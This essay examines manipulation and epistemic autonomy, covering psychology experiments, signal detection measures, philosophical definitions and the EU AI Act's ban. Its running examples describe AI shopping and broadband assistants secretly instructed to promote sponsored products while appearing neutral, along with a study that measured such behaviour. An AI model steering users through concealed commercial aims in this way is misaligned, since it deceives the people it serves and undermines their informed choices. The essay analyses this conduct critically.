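# Can people detect influence they cannot perceive? Manipulation, epistemic autonomy and trust in information

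## What it means for an influence to go unperceived

Influence is hidden when it changes what people believe or choose while they are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Psychologists study it with words and images shown too briefly to see, and computer scientists now run experiments in which chatbots influence people. Philosophers and lawyers ask when hidden influence amounts to manipulation. They dispute the definition of manipulation, but the term roughly covers objectionable influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and then accept or reject.

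Discussions of the subject often merge four questions: whether the target noticed the influence, whether it worked, whether it was wrong, and whether people can still tell good sources of information from bad ones. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a shopper may recognize how an advertisement is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded to buy the product, while a message flashed too fast to read may go unnoticed and have no effect.

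### Four things a person can miss

Suppose a woman asks a bookshop's chat assistant for a thriller. The assistant offers five titles, praises one at length and says another drags in the middle. She buys the one it praised, not knowing that the publisher paid for the praise. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a similar shop and had about two thousand people use it.

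The buyer read every word of the stimulus, meaning whatever does the influencing. A subliminal stimulus, by contrast, is too brief, too faint or too well masked for anyone to perceive consciously. The buyer may still miss the effect, for instance that the remark about the slow middle put her off a book she had been leaning towards. She may also miss the intention, which was to sell one particular title. And she may mistake the source, since the preference expressed by the shop's assistant came from a publisher.

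Psychologists have drawn finer distinctions about people's awareness of a stimulus and its effect. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments on self-knowledge, distinguishes people who do not know that a stimulus was there, people who do not know that they responded, and people who know both but miss the connection. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) identifies five points at which awareness can fail, from the event in the world to the act of choosing. For example, a diner may not notice where a dish was on the menu, and a doctor may see every feature of a mammogram without knowing how she weighs them. Neither scheme includes awareness of who is behind a stimulus or what they want.

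Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so. They don't count her choice as unconsciously influenced, because when she ordered she could state the belief that led her to it. By the same standard, the book buyer may know that she chose the book because it sounded gripping. Only the source of the influence and the intention behind it are hidden from her, and an experimenter who asked about her reasons would notice nothing wrong.

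The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates covert influence from covert intent. Othello hears everything Iago tells him and misjudges only his aim, whereas a teenager nagging for a phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. With software, it is also unclear whose intention counts. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that most philosophers think only something capable of intentions can manipulate, so a program would be at most the instrument of a person or company, though a few allow for unwitting manipulation. If a bookshop's software assistant gradually came to favour profitable books without anyone wanting it to, the effect on a buyer would be the same as if someone had intended it, but there would be no intention for her to discover.

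Both kinds of concealment bear on epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own beliefs, including the choice of whom to rely on. According to the encyclopedia's entry, autonomy may require critical reflection on what moves us, and we can't reflect on an influence we don't notice. A hidden source interferes with the choice of whom to rely on. Nobody can check everything, so relying on a knowledgeable bookseller is a sensible way to choose a book, but the buyer did not have the adviser she thought she was relying on.

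### Finding out by comparison

People who are unaware that a stimulus exists cannot report its influence on them, as Nisbett and Wilson observe. This is trivially true and needs no experiment, but it applies only to introspection about unseen stimuli. Whether people notice an effect, guess an intention or recognise a source has to be measured. For example, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) scores how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

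People can also discover an influence without introspection. Indirect detection here means finding, by comparison, a difference that an influence may leave even when nobody can feel it. For example, a film frame shown too briefly to see is easy to find when someone steps through the film.

A person can compare their current view with an earlier one, but they need a written record of it, because memory tends to change along with the opinion. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) in which high school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the transport of pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups, each with a well-prepared confederate of the experimenters who argued against whatever the others believed. Most of those who had favoured busing now opposed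 it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that the answers were on file. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered accurately. Those who had turned against busing recalled, on average, having opposed it all along, and no one reported that the discussion had changed their position.

A record would have shown those students that their views had changed, but not what changed them or whether the change was justified, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Researchers can find the cause by randomly assigning people to different treatments and comparing the results. If buyers with a paid-for assistant choose sponsored books far more often than buyers without one, the assistant caused the difference, whatever the buyers say. This method works on groups, so it cannot show whether any one buyer would have picked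 the same book anyway.

People can, however, compare their decisions across cases. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), an essay on biases that people cannot feel, describes a hypothetical employer who is indifferent between two identical CVs, one from a man and one from a woman. When the CVs also differ in some other way, say a PhD against an MBA, the employer consistently prefers the man's. In any single case the employer feels a pull and cannot tell how much of it comes from the degree, but the preference for men would be plain across many cases with the degrees swapped around.

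Consulting an independent source takes the least effort of these checks and is probably the best one for the book buyer. She might learn from two minutes of reading reviews that the thriller is mediocre. She would then know that the advice was lopsided, but not why. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so their experiment measures what people notice within the conversation, while a shopper at home can also use other sources. The check fails if the second source has the same sponsor as the first or has copied from it.

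An outside audit examines the system instead of the person. By comparing transcripts, Salvi and colleagues found that assistants told to promote sponsored books wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others. A buyer in the middle of one conversation has little reason to count words. But Salvi and colleagues also note that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. An audit of the text alone also does not show whether the extra words changed anyone's mind.

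Whether an influence is hidden depends partly on what its target can consult. Under the definition, an influence is hidden if the target could not easily become aware of it, and someone who cannot detect an influence by introspection may still detect it easily with a saved note or a second opinion.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

A study that measures detection by asking people whether they noticed anything should include both manipulated and clean messages. Some people say yes more readily than others, so if every message is manipulated, the number of reports can't separate perceptive readers from suspicious ones. When the study includes both kinds, flagging a manipulated message counts as a hit and flagging a clean one counts as a false alarm.

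Signal detection theory turns these two rates into separate measures of a reader's skill at telling manipulated messages from others and their tendency to flag messages as manipulated. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory applies whenever people must tell two types of stimuli apart. It assumes that every message arouses some suspicion in the reader. Manipulated messages arouse more on average, but suspicion varies from message to message, so the bell curves for manipulated and other messages overlap. The reader flags a message when their suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off.

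Measure suspicion in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average, and assume that both curves are equally wide. Put the average clean message at 0, the average manipulated message at d′ (read "d-prime"), and the cut-off at k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

hit rate H = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate F = Φ(−k)

The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve. Subtracting one z from the other makes the cut-off disappear:

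z(H) − z(F) = (d′ − k) + k = d′

This is sensitivity, and it does not depend on how readily the reader cries foul. Response bias is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = k − d′/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the reader leans neither way, a negative c means they lean towards suspicion, and a positive c means they lean towards acceptance. If a reader flags 70% of manipulated messages and 30% of clean ones, the z of 0.70 is 0.524 and the z of 0.30 is −0.524, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. The table compares this reader with two others. The figures for the sharper reader come from a worked example in WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial.

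| Reader | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 0.524 | −0.524 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 85% | 50% | 1.036 | 0 | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Sharper | 90% | 30% | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The suspicious reader catches more manipulation than the even-handed reader but is no better at telling manipulated messages from clean ones. If a training course made even-handed readers suspicious, a study that counted only hits would report an improvement of 15 percentage points. But most messages in ordinary reading are clean, so the added suspicion falls mostly on them. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 of them manipulated, the suspicious reader catches 15 more than the even-handed reader and wrongly distrusts 180 more. This also reduces epistemic autonomy, because a person who discounts good sources along with bad ones has fewer to rely on.

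People can also be biased toward saying no. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested 25,000 people for inattentional blindness, the failure to report plainly visible things while attending to something else. Participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the critical trial an unexpected shape also appeared. In one experiment, 71% of those shown the shape said they had noticed something unusual, as did 7.2% of those shown nothing extra. These rates give a response criterion (c) of 0.45, which indicates a clear reluctance to say yes. In another experiment, 28.6% of participants said they hadn't noticed an added line, but 63.6% of that group correctly answered which side it had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

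So a person's report of noticing nothing does not prove that they perceived nothing. Each person contributed only one critical trial and the analysis pools them, so the result holds for the group and cannot identify which of the deniers had seen something. It still weakens any study that treats a denial alone as proof of an unperceived influence. According to Newell and Shanks, a better question should ask about whatever actually influenced the choice, come during the choice or immediately after it, and offer the same cues that the choice did. The answer should not depend on irrelevant factors such as a wish to look good.

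### How large an effect is

Sensitivity measures how well people recognise an influence. The size of its effect on them is a separate quantity, which researchers report in two main ways.

The effect on choices is usually given as a difference in percentage points, which is one percentage minus another. In the bookshop experiment, 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page picked a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% of those whose assistant was promoting sponsored titles. The difference is 38.8 percentage points. The relative increase is 173%, which sounds more dramatic but means little without the starting level. The 38.8 points is a net figure, so it doesn't show exactly how many people changed their choice. The sales talk may have put some buyers off while persuading a larger number.

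Opinions measured on a scale need a different measure, because a five-point difference may be large on one questionnaire and trivial on another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation of the answers. If one group averages 50 on a 100-point scale, an influenced group averages 55, and the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average member of the influenced group then scores higher than about 60% of the other group. This measure is easily confused with d′, which is also expressed in standard deviations. A d′ of 1 describes how well readers distinguish manipulated messages from clean ones, and readers who can tell them apart that well may still be influenced by both.

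Different kinds of study measure different things. In a laboratory, experimenters can control exactly what people are able to see and so establish whether an unseen word had any effect, though often only on minor choices and for a short time. Randomised experiments with AI assistants show an assistant's average effect in the setting tested. Field studies observe people where they really vote and shop, but unless exposure was assigned at random, a change of opinion may have some other cause. Surveys of trust record whom people believe, but they can't show whether that trust is well placed without a separate measure of accuracy. Trials of warnings and detection tools have to include messages that aren't manipulative, to show whether people have become better at detecting manipulation or just more suspicious of every message. None of these studies can measure whether an influence was wrong,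 because that depends on what manipulation is and why people object to it.

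## Philosophical and legal tests for manipulation

Philosophers ask which influences are manipulative and, separately, when and why manipulation is wrong. The answer to each question limits the answer to the other. If manipulation includes every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then charm, encouragement and wearing a smart suit to a job interview are all wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would accept this conclusion.

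Most definitions of manipulation offer a necessary condition, which every case must meet, or a sufficient condition, which only manipulation meets. One clear counterexample refutes either kind, which is why much of the debate consists of examples. The encyclopedia's entry gives several in which Irving has run out of arguments for what he wants Tonya to do. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk or make her doubt her own judgment. People ordinarily call these tactics manipulation, so a good definition should include them or explain why ordinary speech is mistaken.

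### Bypassing reason

The simplest proposal is that manipulation influences people without engaging their capacity to reason. The example that best supports it is subliminal advertising as popularly described, in which a message to drink Coke, shown too briefly to see, sends someone to the fridge without any deliberation. Such messages probably don't work that way, but if they did, most people would readily call them manipulation. The philosopher Eric Cave also counts appeals to motives that people don't know they have as manipulation.

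Taken strictly, the proposal that manipulation bypasses deliberation leaves out nearly all ordinary manipulation. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do and considers her guilt in deciding. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes too much. A graphic picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, and a suit worn to an interview is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like, but neither seems manipulative. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but the definition would then have to specify which ones, and that is close to the question it was meant to answer.

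Later writers have suggested that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act for reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. This fits Irving's exaggerations well, since Tonya may reason flawlessly from the distorted picture he gives her. The harder question is which reasons matter. If a friend gets a smoker to quit by playing on his vanity, the smoker does what his health gives him every reason to do, but not for the sake of his health. Renzo counts doing the right thing for the wrong reason as a failure, while someone concerned only with what people do would not.

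### Hidden influence

Other definitions use the target's lack of awareness as a test for manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes an early version by the political theorist Alan Ware, who gave four conditions for A to manipulate B. First, A changes what B values or chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it. Second, A does this by restricting or structuring B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. Third, B does not know or understand how A is affecting the choice. Fourth, a moral agent in A's position would normally be responsible for the results.

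Alan Strudler considers it sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". In an especially influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its target could not easily notice. They also require the influence to succeed, so a salesman whose customer sees through him has only tried to manipulate her.

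Misdirection fits this definition well, as does gaslighting, which makes people distrust their own judgment. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because someone who argues does so openly and a robber needs the victim to understand the threat.

Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), discusses Anne Barnhill's case of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York, a city her father thinks too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what he is doing, what he wants and how it is affecting her. A child who nags for an ice cream hides even less. Yet people readily describe both the father and the child as manipulative.

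Defenders of hiddenness can reply that if Janice could have resisted her father, she made her own choice for a bad reason, and if she could not, he coerced her. Either way, he did not take the decision out of her hands without her knowledge, which they think is what distinguishes manipulation. The reply is consistent, but it treats all open influence as either coercion or a reason the person is free to reject, and some influence fits neither category well. Guilt is not a threat, and repeating a reproach until someone gives in is not much like offering her a reason. Klenk also points out that the philosopher Allen Wood, discussing advertising that manipulates people without deceiving them, finds the lack of deception "more appalling than reassuring". Even people who disagree with Wood understand his complaint, which would be odd if open manipulation were a contradiction in terms.

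Hiddenness is not sufficient for manipulation either. In Klenk's example, a nurse assisting at an operation affects the patient without the patient noticing. This is not manipulation, because the nurse is not trying to escape the patient's attention. A defender of the hiddenness test could add that the influencer must intend the concealment. That would exclude the nurse, but an experiment showing that people missed an influence would then not show that anyone had manipulated them.

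Klenk's further objection to the hidden-influence view is less convincing, and the guilt trip remains the more serious problem. On this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice, so whether he is a manipulator depends on her reaction and perhaps on luck. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to victims and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. But deception also depends on the victim's reaction. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one, and we still blame him for trying. Someone who holds the hidden-influence view can likewise condemn attempts to manipulate.

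### Hidden intent

Perhaps manipulators need to hide only their aims. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from their real ones. Iago's false friendship with Othello is one example. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives another, in which a politician who does not care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters have accepted sound arguments for a true conclusion and are wrong only about her motives. If they had known her motives, they might not have voted for her.

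Open pressure is again a problem for the requirement that manipulators hide their intentions, since adolescents who push a friend to smoke do not hide that they want him to smoke. Gregory Whitfield weakens the requirement so that a manipulator's methods need only make the intention deniable. Janice's father could perhaps insist that he was just expressing his worries, but the child who wants an ice cream could not deny the intention, and nagging does not seem to depend on deniability. Concealing an aim is also not enough for manipulation, if luring someone to their own surprise party does not count as manipulation.

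### The disclosure test

Strudler's wording suggests a practical check, the disclosure test, for whether an influence would still work if the target knew about it. If the bookshop customer would have ignored the assistant's praise on learning that the publisher had paid for the praise, it worked because the payment was hidden.

Some manipulation still works after it is disclosed, because people can understand an influence and still be unable to resist it. Janice's father could admit what he was doing, and she would probably still cancel. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are there and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children.

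Influence can be innocent even if disclosing it would undermine it. An interviewer might be less impressed by a well-dressed candidate on learning that he had borrowed the suit that morning, but most people would not say that he had manipulated her by wearing it.

The answer also depends on which fact the target learns. The book buyer already knows that the assistant praised one title at length, and she may assume that a shop wants to sell books. She does not know about the publisher's payment. An experimenter who told her something she already knew, instead of disclosing the payment, would wrongly conclude that the influence did not depend on her ignorance.

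Propaganda can work even if nobody believes it, because people may not know what others believe. Klenk quotes a wartime case from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew that the promise was false. But white soldiers could not be sure that the Black soldiers knew this, or that their own comrades trusted them, and the army withdrew the Black units.

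The disclosure test is still useful because researchers can run it as an experiment. They disclose a fact about the influence to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups. They learn whether the influence relied on participants not knowing that fact, but they must judge separately whether it was manipulative.

### Trickery and pressure

Writing about politics in 1980, Robert Goodin defined manipulation as the deceptive use of power against what people would otherwise have willed. Noggle doubts that manipulators have to deceive. His example is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and implied that Barry Goldwater might start a war. People often cite the advertisement as manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

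Noggle's own 1996 account is broader. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Othello is the best example, since Iago gives him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The account also covers guilt trips that make the target feel far more guilt than the occasion deserves.

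Whether an act is manipulative then often depends on whose ideals count. Noggle used the influencer's ideals, just as whether someone is lying depends on what he himself believes to be false. On that version, an alarmist who spreads a panic he sincerely shares is not manipulating anyone. Nor is Janice's father, who in Barnhill's example thinks extreme guilt is appropriate. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which both could be manipulators. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

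Emotional blackmail is a problem for either version. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he made. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate. The environmental politician is also a problem, because her voters believe what they ought to believe.

Blackmail is easier to explain as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could refuse, so this is not quite coercion, but refusing is awkward, so it is not rational persuasion either. They place manipulation between the two. But manipulation doesn't require pressure, since misdirection like a conjuror's involves none. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only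 that some manipulation takes this form.

An obvious remedy is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978, in which a manipulator deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness. This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both involve a mistake, since trickery gives people a faulty belief or emotion and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys the ice cream may have reasonably judged that ten minutes of quiet is worth the price.

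Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. Cohen argues that people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a machine. Features such as exploiting a psychological weakness or lacking transparency add to the resemblance, but none is required, and there is no sharp boundary. This account explains why proposed definitions keep meeting counterexamples, but it is less helpful for deciding borderline cases.

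### Careless influence

According to Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, all manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Roughly, they would have used the method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

This account handles cases that the others cannot. The nagging child uses whatever gets results. The environmental politician offered good reasons, but she chose them because they won votes, and she would have scowled instead if that had won more. The account also explains why the hidden-influence view is appealing, because people who don't care whether others understand their situation often leave them uninformed.

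*Interpersonal Manipulation* has a more formal version, with two conditions that an honest persuader meets:

- if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the persuader would have chosen a different one;
- the method chosen does reveal reasons to the target.

Breaking either condition is enough for manipulation. The politician breaks the one about choosing a different method. A devoted teacher whose explanation is too muddled to help anyone breaks the condition that the method must reveal reasons, but it would be strange to call her a manipulator. The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* does not count her as one, because she cares whether her pupils understand.

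Klenk's account is also very broad. It probably covers someone who tells a joke to cheer up a friend, since that person wants to change how the friend feels and is unlikely to think about revealing reasons. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, and that some coercion may count as manipulation. He can accept this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition, but wrong where the situation calls for persuasion.

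Advertising shows how much depends on the influencer's attitude. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of the people who pass it. The marketer does have to care about informing them, though. If she would have switched to a misleading poster had it sold more, then the honest poster is careless influence, and no one could tell by reading it. Klenk suggests using causal modelling to investigate such cases by asking how the choice of method changes when a method that reveals reasons is available. This is difficult with a person, whose past choices cannot be rerun, but with software an investigator can change the facts, run the system again and see whether the sales pitch changes.

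### Sunstein and respect for deliberation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing with regulation in mind, proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. The difficulty is that applying the word "sufficiently" requires a moral judgment about how much reflection an influencer owes the target. Klenk objects that many influences, such as cheerful music in a shop, do not aim at reflection, and that this alone does not make them manipulative.

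Sunstein's 2025 book puts more weight on trickery and respect. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective and deliberative choice. As a joking example, he tells the interviewer that he worked on the book for 15 years and doesn't know how he, his two children and his two dogs will cope if people dislike it. This is an obvious guilt trip, so "trickery" must have a wide sense here for the definition to cover it.

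The better cases in Sunstein's *Manipulation* are commercial. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees, and a property company draws tenants' attention to the monthly rent and away from very high running costs. Every figure may be accurate. Sunstein also counts hiding crucial information and burying important terms in fine print as manipulation in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*. These cases suit his account because the customer deliberates without the relevant facts in view.

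Sunstein's book contains two quite different accounts of manipulation, and he doubts that any single account covers everything. This may not matter much to a lawmaker. Sunstein wants a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and a rough definition is adequate if it picks out the kinds a regulator should pursue.

### Nudges and unavoidable framing

Sunstein is better known for nudges, an idea he developed with the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the salad at eye level, or a surgeon might say that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients are more likely to agree to it than if they hear that it has a 10% death rate.

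Defenders of nudging often argue that some framing is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one first. If people will be influenced in some direction anyway, choosing a helpful direction seems harmless.

The encyclopedia's entry responds with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the bump Jones chose to give.

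The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, since deliberate influence is not always permissible just because some influence is inevitable. But it does not show that nudges are manipulative. Jones harms his rival for his own benefit, while the cafeteria manager is trying to help. The manager also had no neutral arrangement to choose, whereas Jones could have stood still. The remaining question is whether the chosen frame helps people see their situation or exploits a quirk in how they see it.

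Whether the cafeteria manager is manipulating customers depends on the definition. Klenk says he is, because he picks a layout for its effect on salad sales and not for what it reveals. This is harder to say on Noggle's 1996 account, because the manager does not clearly want to produce any faulty belief or emotion. On the hidden-influence view, he might not count as manipulating anyone if he put up a sign reading "We put the salad here so that you'll eat more of it". People worry less about purely informational nudges, such as nutrition labels, although a label's designer still chooses which facts to include.

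### When manipulation is wrong

A manipulative nudge is not necessarily wrong. Most philosophers reject the view that manipulation is always wrong, and the encyclopedia's entry shows why with another version of the Irving and Tonya example. Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who can find it only by manipulating her. Few people would say that he shouldn't manipulate her.

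They may still disagree about what they have conceded. On one view, manipulation always counts against an action but saving lives outweighs it here, so Irving should use an honest method whenever one would work equally well. On another, the presumption against manipulation does not apply at all in some settings. For example, no one needs to apologise for a feint in football or for moving a theatre audience to tears. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people constantly use small non-rational influences to put one another at ease.

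Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because people object even to manipulation that benefits them. The usual alternative explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. But suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that he briefly overrode her judgment to protect it in the long run.

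### The ban in the EU AI Act

European Union law takes a narrower approach. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans certain manipulation by AI systems without defining manipulation in general. The ban applies when three conditions are met: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide as they otherwise would not have; and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a complementary ban, in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

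The manipulation ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission issued draft guidance two days later, and the final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission understands each element of the ban.

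**Technique.** The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include text flashed too quickly to register and images embedded in other images. Freshfields, another law firm, gives examples of manipulative and deceptive techniques. A manipulative system might play background audio that makes people anxious and so changes what they do, while a deceptive chatbot might imitate the voice of a friend or relative and pretend to be that person. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. European law therefore does not require a technique to be hidden, and Zaire's baby adverts would not be exempt merely because she understood them.

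The ban applies if a system has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. On Belohrad's account, by contrast, there would be no manipulator without a concealed intention. The word "purposefully" in the ban, however, suggests that intent still matters. The Commission takes it to cover techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or that objectively aim to, and Freshfields notes that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. An assistant that gradually came to favour profitable books, without anyone intending it, would be a difficult case.

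**Impaired decision.** The influence has to reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, and it has to change what they decide. A randomised experiment can establish that an influence changed decisions within a group, but not that it changed any one member's decision. Article 5(1)(a) refers to groups as well as individuals.

The Commission contrasts such distortion with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that the information is accurate and people remain free to assess it. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as inherently manipulative. It becomes a concern when advertisers use techniques that subvert autonomy or exploit vulnerabilities, and the Commission suggests that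 complying with data protection law should reduce the risk.

The **significant harm** requirement excludes most everyday manipulation. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, but it has to be serious. If a publisher secretly pays for praise and someone buys a dull thriller because of it, the buyer loses a few euros and an evening. Other consumer law may forbid the hidden payment, but Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly does not. The requirement also limits the ban on subliminal techniques, because messages that a company flashes to control viewers are unlikely to harm anyone if they have no effect.

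Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). These additions do not concern influence over decisions. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine under the new ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the rest of Article 5.

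*EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing further rules under the Act, including new transparency requirements, on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the Commission gained powers to evaluate AI models and restrict their access to the market, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers concern the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models and are separate from the manipulation ban.

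### One case, ten answers

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant which of two broadband contracts to choose. The company that runs the assistant has secretly instructed it to promote one of them. Everything the assistant tells him is true, but it lists the advantages of that contract and leaves out those of the other. He signs up for the one it recommends.

| Test | Is it manipulation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
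| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | He considers the arguments and accepts them. |
| Damaging reasoning (Renzo) | Probably | The company uses his ability to weigh reasons while keeping half of them from him. |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, if he could not easily find out | He sees the arguments but not the assignment that selected them. |
| Hidden intent (Belohrad) | Yes, if the assistant poses as neutral | The company wants to sell one contract and appears to want to help him choose. |
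| Disclosure | Unknown until someone tries it | He might discount the advice, or might find the arguments good anyway. |
| Trickery (Noggle's 1996 account) | Depends on what the company believes | It is trickery if the company thinks he is giving one side too much weight, but not if it sincerely thinks the contract is best for him. |
| Pressure | No | Refusing costs him nothing. |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Probably | The company would have promoted the contract by other means if honest arguments had not worked. |
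| Respect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Probably | He deliberates without knowing a fact that he would want to know. |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Not prohibited, in all likelihood | A poor broadband deal is not significant harm. |

The legal answer would be less certain if the man were choosing a risky loan or a medical treatment. The other legal elements would still have to be met, and a regulator would need to show that giving accurate but selective information was a manipulative or deceptive technique. The honest wording makes this harder to prove, but the secret assignment makes it hard to call the advice transparent persuasion.

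A trial lawyer also makes an honest, one-sided argument for an assigned client, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. The jury knows whom she represents, and it hears from the other side. If the assistant disclosed which contract it had to promote, its influence would no longer be hidden and the man would know to treat its advice as advocacy, but he still would not have heard the case for the other contract.

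## The argument that hidden influence is the most dangerous kind

Many people fear influence they cannot detect more than influence they can detect. Someone who recognises an advertisement can discount it, and someone who is threatened at least knows who is making her act.

1. People can resist an influence only if they notice it.
2. They do not notice hidden influence.
3. So hidden influence meets no resistance.
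4. People complain only about what they notice, so hidden influence draws no complaint.
5. Someone whose influence meets neither resistance nor complaint can repeat it without limit.
6. So hidden influence is the most dangerous kind.

The conclusion does not follow from these steps alone. A weak influence repeated for years may do less damage than a single threat, so the argument holds only if hidden influence is about as strong as open influence, or if repetition makes up the difference. This gap is easy to miss because the usual examples describe hidden influence that works.

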